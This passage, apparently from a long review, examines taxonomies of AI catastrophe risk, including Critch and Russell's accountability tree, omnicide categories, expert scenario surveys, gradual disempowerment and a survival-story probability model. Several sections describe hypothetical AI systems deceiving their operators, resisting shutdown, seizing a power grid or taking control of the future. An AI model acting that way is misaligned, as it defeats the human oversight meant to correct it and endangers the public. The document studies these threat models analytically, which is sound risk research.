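- Type 5: A, B, C and D, but not E
- Type 6: A, B, C, D and E

Any harm falls into exactly one type, provided each question it reaches in the tree has an answer. The tree repeats the division into brick and non-brick five times, and checking it requires no knowledge of AI. A newly discovered harm can't refute the tree, though it might show that the types are unhelpful.

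The guarantee fails if a question has no answer. "Is the owner at home?" has no answer for a house that nobody owns, and "Did the creators expect a major impact?" has no answer if the creators never formed a common view. Types 2 to 6 all depend on what the creators expected or intended, and the first question removes the cases in which it makes no sense to ask about that. This is why Critch and Russell call Type 1 a hedge against the other five being non-exhaustive.

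The hedge works better for several organizations with different aims than for disagreement inside one organization. In the Type 4 story, some employees see the danger, but the company carries on. The company is accountable, but whether it "expected" the harm depends on whose beliefs count as the company's.

The answer to the first question also depends on what is being classified. Many companies contributed to the flash crash, so the crash as a whole is Type 1. But each trading program had a single creator, who probably expected no major impact on society, so an investigator classifying one program's part in the crash would call it Type 2.

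### Fault trees and their catch-all branches

Critch and Russell take their reasoning from fault tree analysis, which they describe as a way for safety engineers to make sure they have covered all possible failures. If the branches at every node are logically exhaustive, the ends of the branches do cover every circumstance, but engineers don't usually build fault trees this way. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a guide for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn that a fault tree "is not a model of all possible system failures". It contains only the faults that the analyst considers realistic.

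Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a more conventional fault tree for AI. At the top, an AI far more intelligent than humans gains control of the world and causes a catastrophe. For this to happen, six conditions must all hold, including that someone builds an AI able to improve itself, that containment fails, and that humans fail to make the AI's goals safe. Humans can fail at this because nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the code contains an error, or an adversary interferes, or through "other failure".

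The "other failure" category makes that list complete by logic because it includes every cause that Barrett and Baum did not think of. TASRA has no box labeled "other", but its "no" branches have much the same effect. "Worse than expected" covers every unforeseen harm from a large, well-meant project, whatever the mechanism.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical methods assume analysts can specify a system's failures in advance. Engineers can more or less do this for a nuclear plant but not for a general-purpose AI. Critch and Russell avoid this difficulty by asking about the AI's creators rather than the AI itself, but their finished tree therefore contains almost nothing about how AI fails.

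### The objection to Yampolskiy

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI system can become dangerous into eight categories, based on timing and cause. The timing is either before or after deployment, and there are four causes: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, meaning that the system modified itself. For example, hackers might reverse the objective of a program for curing cancer so that it tries to maximize cancer, which falls under "on purpose, after deployment". A cosmic ray flipping a crucial bit in the hardware falls under "environment, after deployment".

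Slattery and colleagues chose this taxonomy as the starting point for MIT's causal taxonomy partly because they found it simple and comprehensive. Critch and Russell call it useful but non-exhaustive, because it presumes that an AI's creators have a unified intention. When several systems with different objectives interact, their creators may have no such intention.

The flash crash tests this objection. Presumably nobody caused it on purpose, and it could have happened without a mistake in any single program and without any program modifying itself. That leaves "environment", which Yampolskiy defines as miscellaneous cases related to a system's surroundings. A trading program's surroundings include other companies' programs, so the crash fits this category, though it fits awkwardly alongside cosmic rays. Yampolskiy also mentions that groups of individually safe AIs may be dangerous together,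 but in a passage on self-improving systems, where few readers would look for an account of a stock market crash. The objection is therefore right that the grid makes such cases easy to overlook, but it is probably too strong as a claim that the grid isn't exhaustive.

Some of Yampolskiy's cases, in turn, fit poorly into TASRA. One is a hostile AI that astronomers extract from an alien radio signal. Unless the aliens count as a unified group, this AI would be Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", although no one on Earth built it.

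Yampolskiy's grid has a more serious problem with overlap. Yampolskiy says that most of the problems could go in several categories, and the paper lists each under the most likely one. TASRA's sequence of questions at least rules out such overlap in principle.

### Sorting by prime numbers

Critch and Russell point out that an exhaustive taxonomy can still be useless. Their example sorts AI harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month, so a disaster on the 7th goes in one category and a disaster on the 8th in the other. The categories have no gaps or overlaps, and two coders who knew the dates would reach a kappa of 1, but sorting harms this way doesn't show how to prevent them. Critch and Russell consider a taxonomy useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

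People who build taxonomies can check exhaustiveness and usefulness separately, as Nickerson and colleagues' method requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) does so for a scheme that describes potential misusers of AI by six attributes, which have a total of 29 tiers.

### Five ways to kill nearly everyone

Critch and Tsimerman wrote for people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask "But how?" Their domain is AI-driven omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. The first question is whether an intent to kill lay behind it. If so, the category depends on who had that intent. They illustrate each of the five categories with a story:

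- *Unintentional.* Robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber humans as consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve.
- *States.* Countries program their drone armies to retaliate automatically when an opponent crosses a "red line", and a small violation escalates into a world war.
- *Institutions.* A robotics company in conflict with governments releases a lethal pathogen, hoping to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip.
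- *Individuals.* Terrorists rehearse the destruction of humanity in simulated worlds until the plan works.
- *AI.* A social media AI that wants to avoid being shut off obtains a more general AI, and the two take control. Their regime later harvests the surviving humans as raw material.

The split between intentional and unintentional is complete by logic, but the four holders of intent are only a list, which could leave something out. In practice this hardly matters, since it is difficult to think of a fifth. A human mind copied into a computer, one of the dangers Yampolskiy discusses, could count as an individual or as an AI, but the list would still cover it.

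### How the order of categories changes the counts

More than one party can intend to kill, so the four intentional categories overlap. Critch and Tsimerman make them exclusive by filing each scenario under the first category that fits.

Suppose a state tells an AI to design a virus that will kill an enemy's population. The AI wants to get rid of all humans and secretly changes the design so that the virus kills everyone. Both the state and the AI intended to kill. States come before AI in the published order, so this counts as an omnicide by a state. If the order were reversed, it would count as an omnicide by AI.

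Now take ten invented scenarios. In four of them only a state intends to kill, in two only an AI does, and in the other four both do:

| Order | Filed under states | Filed under AI |
|---|---|---|
| States first | 8 | 2 |
| AI first | 4 | 6 |

An official who saw the first row might spend most of the budget on arms control, while one who saw the second might spend it on research into AI systems' goals.

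The published order heavily favors states. Each of the four parties either intends to kill or doesn't, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and in one of them nobody does. Of the other 15, the rule puts eight under states, four under institutions, two under individuals and one under AI. These counts are not probabilities, because the combinations needn't be equally likely. The AI category contains only cases in which no human meant to kill anyone. Treating the four parties as facets, with a "yes" or "no" for each, would keep all the information and make the order irrelevant. But the "yes" answers would no longer add up to the number of scenarios, which may be why people prefer a single list.

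Some of the paper's own stories are hard to classify even with the order fixed. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people and nearly everyone died as a result. They compare this to transferred intent, the legal doctrine under which a murderer is also guilty of murdering bystanders. In the story about institutions, a government attacks a robotics company with military force before any company releases a pathogen. If that attack was meant to kill and led to the omnicide, the first category that fits is states. In the AI story, human factions fight a world war before the AIs exterminate the survivors. Even in the "unintentional" story, machines kill violent protesters as pests.

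One can defend the published placements by arguing that these earlier killings did not cause the final one. That may well be right, but it is a judgment about causes, and the rule doesn't help two coders agree on it.

TASRA's questions also come in a fixed order, with similar effects. The 2025 tree puts the drone war under states. In TASRA, the war is arguably Type 1 because several governments built the drones and no unified group is accountable for all of them, so it never reaches the question about state actors.

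### An AI with harmful goals of its own

None of TASRA's questions concerns what the AI itself is trying to do. Suppose an AI comes to value its own survival, deceives its operators and seizes a country's power grid. Its type depends entirely on who made it and what they thought:

| Creators | Type |
|---|---|
| A loose collection of programmers, none of them in charge | 1 |
| A laboratory that thought it was a minor research prototype | 2 |
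| A company that expected a big success and no serious danger | 3 |
| A company that knew of the danger and went ahead | 4 |
| Terrorists who wanted to hurt people | 5 |
| An army that wanted a weapon | 6 |

Critch and Russell discuss this kind of behavior under Type 3. An AI that learns from users' feedback might learn to trick them into thinking it is more helpful than it is, and it has an incentive to stop them from turning it off. This behavior fits naturally under Type 3 if the AI's makers meant well and did not foresee great danger.

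Some creators do foresee such harm. The paper opens with a 2023 statement, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If one of those executives runs the company that builds the AI that seizes the grid, its creators arguably expected a substantial risk and intended no harm, which makes the case Type 4, "willful indifference." That is a strange name for the attitude of someone who warned the public, perhaps spent heavily on safety, and built the system anyway for fear that a less careful rival would do it first.

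TASRA therefore has six places for an AI with harmful goals, and the totals for the six types would not show how much of the danger comes from such systems. This matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to fund research on deceptive AI, but little to a court deciding whom to blame, which would mainly consider what the creators knew. The 2025 tree does have a category for AI's own intent, although the filing rule keeps it small.

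### "Major" and "substantial"

A yes-or-no question with a vague word still gives one careful coder a partition, but two coders may draw the line in different places. Suppose a company privately estimates a 3% chance that its new model will seriously harm society. A coder who takes "substantial risk" to mean more than 1% will go on to Type 4, which implies something close to recklessness, while one who takes it to mean more than 10% will stop at Type 3, which implies an honest mistake.

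If two coders disagree on any one question, they will put the harm in different types, because one stops there and the other goes on. If they agree on each question 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will give the same answers to all five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. That might make the deliberate harms at the end of the tree the hardest to classify consistently. But a delivery drone loaded with explosives leaves little doubt about intent, so actual agreement on those harms could be higher. Neither of Critch's papers reports a test with independent coders.

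One of TASRA's stories shows how such a disagreement could arise. Scientists publish an algorithm that predicts, among other things, whether a person will be arrested. Employers turn away the people it flags, some of them steal to get by, and the arrests confirm the predictions. Critch and Russell classify this story as Type 1. But the scientists look like a unified group of creators, and if they expected no major impact, the story belongs under Type 2. Critch and Russell also cite it in their discussion of Type 2, as an example of technology outgrowing its creators' likely intentions.

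Defining a "major impact" numerically would help TASRA to some extent. Jackson and colleagues criticize "meaningful uplift", a phrase used in AI safety policies for the help an AI gives someone making a biological weapon, as too vague to enforce consistently. They contrast it with SB 53, a California law that defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Even with a numerical threshold, coders would still have to find out what the creators expected, and a company facing a lawsuit has a strong incentive to say it expected no harm.

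### Extinction without killing

Critch and Tsimerman exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because omnicide requires killing. They reason that killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologize in case the omission is "a conceptual or moral failing". The tree therefore covers humanity starving after machines take over the farmland, but not humanity dying out because people come to prefer AI companions and stop having children.

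This is a limit on the domain, not a gap in the categories, but it is easy to forget when using the results. Critch and Tsimerman call it a tautology that preventing all five pathways is necessary for human survival. It isn't sufficient, since humanity could still end through childlessness or an asteroid impact. A forecaster who assigned a probability to each branch and added them up would get the chance that AI kills nearly everyone, not the chance that AI causes extinction.

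### Using a tree to find new risks

A taxonomy can have a category for every case without helping people think of each one. The overheated atmosphere that Bostock thought forecasters had overlooked fits under "unintentional omnicide", but someone could read that label without thinking of it. The fault-tree experiments suggest that broad headings bring few specific causes to mind.

Critch and Russell answer that a good basis of division directs the search for risks. They chose accountability because it bears on where new risks may emerge and which policies might work. They say it especially highlights the risks of unanticipated interactions between many AI systems and of deliberate misuse. Deliberate misuse was not a new concern, since Yampolskiy had already called malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety.

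Critch and Russell have a better case with interactions between systems. Under Type 1 they describe a "production web", which begins when companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. Because humans are too slow, the automated companies trade more and more with one another, until a group of mining, construction and manufacturing firms can sustain itself without people. Each firm pursues profit and market share, roughly as its human managers did. Together the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and nobody can stop them. This resembles Bostock's overheated atmosphere. MIT's repository had no category for interacting systems until 2025, two years after Critch and Russell made them the first type in their tree.

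It is less clear whether the tree revealed this risk or only gave it a prominent place, because Critch had already told a version of the production web story in a 2021 blog post. A fair test would give some people the tree and others a blank page, then compare how many distinct risks each group identifies.

Prompts more specific than TASRA's would probably work better. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that divides the aspects of an AI system into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (roughly, what the system is in a position to do) and the areas of life it affects. For each aspect, the analyst considers the dangers of competence and of incompetence, then traces paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the system. For the ability to write software, a danger of competence might be cyberattacks, and a danger of incompetence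 might be a hospital database that loses patients' allergy records. Asking whether the system is competent is simple, but it gives the analyst something to look for.

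## Surveys and reviews of AI catastrophe scenarios

Critch's trees cover every catastrophe, but they don't show which ones experts expect. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers to find out. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed the original scenarios of AI catastrophe. Critics had since attacked those scenarios and others had proposed alternatives, often only in blog posts, so it was no longer clear which scenarios researchers found plausible.

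### The 2021 survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent the survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 answered. Respondents were to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then gave the probability that each of five scenarios was what had happened:

- *Superintelligence.* A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world.
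- *What failure looks like, part 1.* Many AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people really care about, and humans gradually lose their influence over the future.
- *What failure looks like, part 2.* Many AI systems come to seek influence for themselves, and humans lose control to them.
- *War.* Developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and there would have been no catastrophe without them.
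- *Misuse.* Someone causes the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI, other than in such a war.

The first is named after Bostrom's 2014 book, and the next two come from a 2019 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A sixth option was "other scenarios".

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, but respondents didn't all think the scenarios were equally likely. 77% of them gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. On average, answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, that figure would have been about 28. Most respondents also weren't confident in their answers, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

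"Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. The students and mechanics in the fault-tree experiments greatly underestimated the "other" category, so 20% may also be too low, but the survey respondents did not treat the list as nearly complete.

The finding that the named scenarios were about equally likely depends on how the survey divided them. In three of the five, AI systems with the wrong goals take control of the future. The median respondent gave those three a combined 50%, which is four or five times the median for war or misuse. If the survey had offered them as one option, the headline would have been that researchers worry mostly about misaligned AI. (The single option might have received somewhat less than 50%, since people tend to give a category more when it is split.)

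### Scenarios that happen together

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett advised readers to treat the results with caution and said they would do many things differently if they repeated the work. They highlighted one limitation in particular, that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. Their definition of misuse removes one overlap by excluding misuse in an AI-driven war, but others remain. For example, if two countries at war give AI systems command of their armies and the systems refuse to give it back, the catastrophe fits both "war" and part 2 of "What failure looks like".

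The published averages may reflect this problem. They range from 15% to 18% for the named scenarios, with 25% for "other", so they add up to between 103% and 112%. If every respondent's answers had added up to 100%, the averages would have too. Overlap would explain the excess, but rounding or skipped questions could too.

An overlap can change which scenario looks most important. Suppose a forecaster assumes that AI has caused a catastrophe and considers each scenario separately. The forecaster thinks it 45% likely that AI systems took over, 40% likely that there was a war, 30% likely that someone misused AI, and 5% likely that it was something else. These invented figures add up to 120% because the forecaster thinks that, in 20% of cases, there was both a war and a takeover. The ranking depends on where those cases go:

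| Where the 20% goes | Takeover | War | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 45% | 20% | 30% |
| War | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| Half to each | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 45% | 40% | 30% |
| Neither | 25% | 20% | 30% |

War ranks first in one row and last in three others, although the forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row. The first three rows have the advantage of adding up to 100% when the 5% for "something else" is included, but a funder who wants to prevent catastrophes should usually care more about the last two.

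If the takeover happened only because of the war, and the war would not have been an existential catastrophe without it, then preventing either one would have prevented the catastrophe. Both deserve full credit, as in the fourth row, and it doesn't matter that the credit adds up to more than 100%. If either alone would have ruined humanity, preventing only one would have achieved nothing in those cases. The fifth row then applies, and misuse moves from last place to first. So the funder needs to know how the two events are connected, which nobody can work out from their separate probabilities.

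*Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on the 24 subdomains of MIT's repository. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of the subdomains if business continues as usual. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization.

Eighteen mutually exclusive events can't each have a probability above 10%, because the total would be above 180%. So unless the experts' judgments are inconsistent, several of these catastrophes could happen in the same five years, or a single catastrophe could count under several subdomains. The individual ratings don't determine the chance of at least one catastrophe, which is above 85% if the 18 are independent but could be barely above 10% if one event would fall under all of them.

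### Too much AI and too little

In the 2021 survey, a catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, using or governing AI differently. This definition covers the cases people usually worry about, but also some odd ones. For example, a nuclear war that destroyed civilization in 2050, before anyone had built a highly capable AI, would count if a well-designed AI would have prevented it.

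A reader objected that this merged two opposite failures, using AI too much and using it too little. One might be a reason to halt AI research and the other a reason to fund it more, so a single probability for both would give no guidance on what to do.

The survey team replied that they had meant to include both kinds of catastrophe, because humanity could have avoided either by making different decisions about AI. They agreed that the instructions should have made this clear. They guessed that most respondents hadn't had the second kind in mind, though another reader's comment suggested to them that it had mattered to some. They also pointed out that they had asked respondents what had gone wrong, not what anyone should do about it.

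That is a fair answer for a survey of causes, but it makes the share for "other" harder to interpret. AI did nothing to make the nuclear war of 2050 worse, so the war fits none of the five named scenarios and belongs under "other". Part of the 20% may therefore come from people who fear that AI will arrive too late, which would not be a reason to look for neglected dangers of AI.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

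Two later papers described a danger that does not depend on any AI system seizing power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Kasirzadeh attributes this view to the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

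Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse. For example, fake videos might destroy trust in elections while cyberattacks exhaust hospitals and automation cuts tax revenue. A power failure that the country could once have handled could then set off a chain of other failures. People usually class such disruptions as social risks, like manipulation, surveillance and discrimination, and keep them separate from existential risks. Kasirzadeh argues that this separation hides how social risks can turn into existential ones.

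Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) called their version "gradual disempowerment". As *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarizes it, people gradually lose their influence over society's main systems as AI overtakes human experts in many connected fields. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep both reasonably content. If AI provides the revenue and does the fighting, that incentive disappears. People can still vote, but the companies that profit from automation gain more and more influence over the government and use it to speed up automation.

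*Why do we need social singularity?* treats both papers as gradual scenarios, which is reasonable, but Kasirzadeh's definition of accumulative risk requires a triggering event and a collapse. Gradual disempowerment requires neither, since the economy could keep growing while people lose their say in it. On a strict reading, gradual disempowerment is neither decisive nor accumulative, so the two types are not exhaustive.

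The decisive and accumulative categories are not clearly exclusive either. If an AI seizes the power grid of a healthy country, that is a decisive catastrophe. If it succeeds only because ten years of cyberattacks and distrust have weakened the country, the seizure arguably also triggers an accumulative one. Kasirzadeh leaves open how much damage it takes for a society to reach the critical threshold, so two coders could easily classify the same case differently. This might not matter much for choosing a policy, since both a stronger society and a safer AI would have helped.

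### Was it already on the 2021 list?

The scenarios in Part 1 of "What failure looks like" and gradual disempowerment both involve many AI systems, slow change, and no single moment that marks the loss of control. One can test whether they are the same scenario under different names by looking for a case that fits one description but not the other.

Suppose every company's AI does exactly what its owner wants. Each owner asks for lower costs and gets them, and eventually hardly anyone has a job or any bargaining power. This is gradual disempowerment, but it isn't part 1, because no AI has pursued a misleading measure. Now suppose police forces tell AI systems to reduce reported crime, and the systems do it by making crimes harder to report. If the same thing happens in every public service, officials keep their jobs and formal authority but base their decisions on false numbers. This fits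 part 1 well, but it need not involve AI replacing people in the way that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The two scenarios overlap, but neither contains the other. Someone who had gradual disempowerment in mind in 2021 could have put it under part 1, as the nearest match, or under "other", and the answers don't show which. The idea was already around, because in 2021 Critch had published the production web story, in which automated companies gradually displace people. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett cited recent stories by Critch and Christiano as evidence that more scenarios were worth exploring. The list had a gap, but it was narrower than a reader of the later papers might think.

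The Future of Life Institute's *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* classes gradual disempowerment as a systemic risk, along with the use of AI in nuclear command. Anyone who combined this list with the 2021 list without reading the descriptions would probably count some of the same danger twice, once as a systemic risk and once under part 1 of "What failure looks like".

Some people doubt that slow loss of control belongs on lists of existential risks. A contributor to *What failure looks like is not an existential risk* expects people to notice their mistake and ban the dangerous use in time, and is encouraged that the United States and China have discussed keeping AI away from control of nuclear weapons. Another participant replies that social media algorithms are already polarizing people. This reply is relevant because a harm can be obvious for years without anyone stopping it. Nuclear weapons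 are also an unusually favorable example for the optimist, since nobody earns a living by handing launch decisions to a machine, while millions of businesses gain from automating ordinary work. If the optimist is right, slow loss of control is a real danger but not an existential risk, and a list of existential risks is complete without it.

### The review of 95 scenarios

*Solving the Right Problem*, a systematic review by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is the most ambitious attempt at a full list of threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment, governance*, the Observatory says it is "aiming for a complete list". Its reason is that researchers often talk past one another because each has a different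 threat model in mind and doesn't state it.

The reviewers found their first documents in academic databases and on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish. They then asked experts to suggest others, including blog posts. Informal sources matter because many scenarios have appeared only there.

A document qualifies if it proposes or substantially develops a threat model, or a way of classifying threat models. The reviewers exclude documents about bias, privacy or misinformation that make no connection to existential outcomes. This is a sensible way to limit the work, but it affects accumulative risk more than any other kind, because the evidence for that risk consists largely of studies of ordinary harms by researchers who had no reason to mention extinction. The reviewers will find accumulative scenarios only where someone like Kasirzadeh has already combined such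 harms into a path to existential catastrophe.

In November 2026, a Ukrainian news site reported what appear to be the results, in *95 сценариев экзистенциальных рисков, связанных с ИИ* ("95 scenarios of existential risks connected with AI"). It attributes the study to "AIxrisks" and names Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech as a co-author, so this is very probably the same review. The researchers examined 3,184 documents, kept 58, and found 95 scenarios, which they sorted into eight categories and three broad groups:

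- AI systems end up in control, because one system dominates, several coordinate, or people gradually hand over their authority.
- A few people end up in control with AI's help, through totalitarian rule or extreme inequality after mass job losses.
- AI increases people's power to destroy, through dangerous new technologies or automated war.

The article gives the groups 60, 1 and 3 scenarios, which add up to 64 rather than the total of 95. If the total is right, at least one of the three figures is wrong. The 1 looks the most doubtful, since that group includes both dictatorship and inequality, but the 60 could also be wrong, so these figures are not a sound basis for concluding that most published scenarios are about AI systems taking control. Even correct counts would only measure what people had written. The researchers warn that the number of scenarios in a category doesn't reflect its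 probability, and that the list isn't final.

The seven kinds of scenario named in these groups provide an outside check on the 2021 survey. "Superintelligence" matches the single dominant system. Part 2 of "What failure looks like" roughly matches several systems that coordinate, and part 1 partly matches gradual handover. "War" matches automated war, and "misuse" is broad enough to include both dangerous technologies and totalitarian rule. Only extreme inequality after mass job losses fits nowhere except "other". The survey's five scenarios therefore cover the seven kinds fairly well, although "misuse" covers two of them by being vague.

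The groups may also overlap. In the inequality scenario, AI takes over most jobs and workers lose their bargaining power to whoever owns the machines. If the owners then leave their decisions to the machines as well, this becomes the handover scenario. A paper that describes the whole sequence could belong to either group.

### When two stories are one scenario

The total of 95 depends on how the reviewers decided that two descriptions were the same scenario. The project's public page has rules for selecting documents but none for merging scenarios, and the news article doesn't explain this either. Without such a rule, nobody can say whether 95 is a large number or a small one. Four stories are enough to show the difficulty:

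| Story | AI systems | Speed | Systems' goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One laboratory's AI seizes control within days | One | Fast | Not what the owners want |
| B. Many companies' AIs seize control together within days | Many | Fast | Not what the owners want |
| C. Many AIs pursue misleading measures, and control slips away over decades | Many | Slow | Not what the owners want |
| D. Many obedient AIs gradually make people unnecessary | Many | Slow | What the owners want |

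Classifying the four stories by outcome gives one scenario, because humans lose control in all of them. Classifying them by any one of the three columns gives two scenarios, but each column divides the stories differently. Using all three columns together gives four scenarios.

A reviewer might use a looser rule and merge any two stories that differ in only one column. A merges with B, B with C, and C with D, so all four become one scenario, even though A and D differ in every column. If the reviewer compares each new story only with the first story in each group, the result depends on the reading order. Starting with A groups A with B and C with D, while starting with B groups A, B and C and leaves D alone.

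Published definitions of a threat model would also lead to different counts. According to LessWrong's *Threat Models (AI)*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah defines an ideal threat model as the combination of a development model, which explains how people come to build a highly capable AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. By this definition, the same takeover counts as two threat models if the AI could be developed in two different ways. *Threat Model Literature Review*, from 2022, classifies threat models by the cause of the problem and the path from there to catastrophe. One of its groups combines two technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, with a single path, in which misaligned AI systems seek power. Specification gaming means that an AI satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose, and goal misgeneralization means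 that an AI learns a goal that fitted its training but not the situations it meets later.

Some of the distinctions can be made exact. *We made a map of the doom debate* defines the multipolar pathway as the one in which no single AI system affects the probability of catastrophe more than all the others combined. This leaves no gap or overlap between cases with one dominant AI and multipolar cases. But the rule is hard to apply, because a case becomes multipolar if the largest system's share of the danger falls from 51% to 49%, and nobody can measure contributions that finely, even after the event.

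Another approach is to describe each scenario along several dimensions instead of counting scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does this, with dimensions that include the number of agents involved. Overlap is then harmless, but the number of possible combinations grows very fast. A researcher who commented on the 2021 survey was building scenarios this way, with three or four options for each dimension, and said that there were tens of millions of unranked combinations. Twelve dimensions with four options each produce nearly 17 million. Most combinations will be implausible or differ in unimportant ways, so someone still has to decide which ones to treat alike.

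Whether two stories count as one scenario should depend on what the list is for. If its users want to choose policies, they can merge stories that the same measures would prevent. Under that rule, A and B might well merge, since better control of misaligned systems would help in both. D would stay separate because its systems already do what their owners want, and making them more obedient would not give anyone else a say.

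The news article reports that the reviewers have written out a sequence of events for each family of scenarios, so that experts can judge every step and watch for early signs. Others could use those sequences to check how the scenarios were merged. Two people could independently mark which of the original descriptions share the same steps, and the reviewers could publish the count under a strict rule and a loose one. If the counts were close, such as 90 and 100, the choice of rule would hardly matter, but if they were as far apart as 20 and 300, the figure of 95 would be unreliable.

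## AI survival stories: calculating a probability from a taxonomy

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) list ways for humanity to survive and use them to calculate "P(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Lists of AI scenarios usually cover ways for things to go wrong. The paper was posted publicly in January 2026, after the journal *Philosophy of AI* had published replies from critics.

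### Two premises and four stories

The argument for doom has two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each survival story makes one of the premises false. In the first two stories below, AI never becomes extremely powerful. In the other two it does, but humanity survives:

- *Technical plateau.* Scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
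- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment.* The goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight.* People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

"Doom" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their personal lives. "Extremely powerful" means powerful enough to cause doom. That might not require superintelligence if millions of human-level systems ran the economy and the weapons. The time frame is a few thousand years.

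Cappelen and colleagues raise a separate difficulty for each story. Recent progress, money and talent all count against a technical plateau. A ban would require the whole world to give up a race that each competitor wants to win. Alignment has to overcome competition for scarce resources and AI systems' reasons to resist human control. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years while AI systems keep improving.

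### The calculation

Doom requires all four stories to fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads and tosses the next coin only after tails. Write T for a technical plateau, C for a cultural plateau, A for alignment and O for oversight, and read the vertical bar as "given that":

P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

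Suppose each story has a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones have failed. Out of 1,600 possible futures, scientific barriers prevent doom in 800. A ban prevents it in 400 of the remaining 800, alignment in 200 of the 400 still left, and oversight in 100 of the last 200. The other 100 futures, or 6.25% of the total, end in doom.

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for five imaginary forecasters:

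| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each of the four stories a 90% chance and the pessimist gives each 10%, so the pessimist's probability of doom is 9⁴ = 6,561 times the optimist's. The paper attributes this ratio to their chances of *survival*, but those are 99.99% and 34.4%, which differ by a factor of less than three. A sixth forecaster gives each story between 5% and 25%. The paper calculates a range for doom of roughly 24% to 81% from this, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%, because 24% would be the result for five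 stories.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of doom is significant, "say at least 5%". They note that even someone 80% confident of a plateau needs at least a 75% chance of survival through alignment or oversight to bring the chance of doom down to 5%. They call this a strong attitude, but the moderate optimist's numbers give exactly 75%, since two safeguards that each fail half the time both fail a quarter of the time. Whether 5% is a reasonable minimum therefore depends much more on how convincing their four difficulties are than on the arithmetic.

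### Failures that come together

The formula is correct whether or not the failures are related, provided each probability takes the earlier failures into account. Multiplying four *overall* failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent.

Suppose that in 100 worlds with extremely powerful AI, alignment fails in 50 and oversight fails in 50. If the failures are independent, oversight fails in half of the worlds where alignment fails, so both fail in 25.

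Now suppose both safeguards depend on whether people can understand what happens inside an AI system. In half the worlds they can, and each safeguard fails 20% of the time. In the other half they can't, and each fails 80% of the time:

| | Worlds | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to understand | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| AI is hard to understand | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
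| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 |

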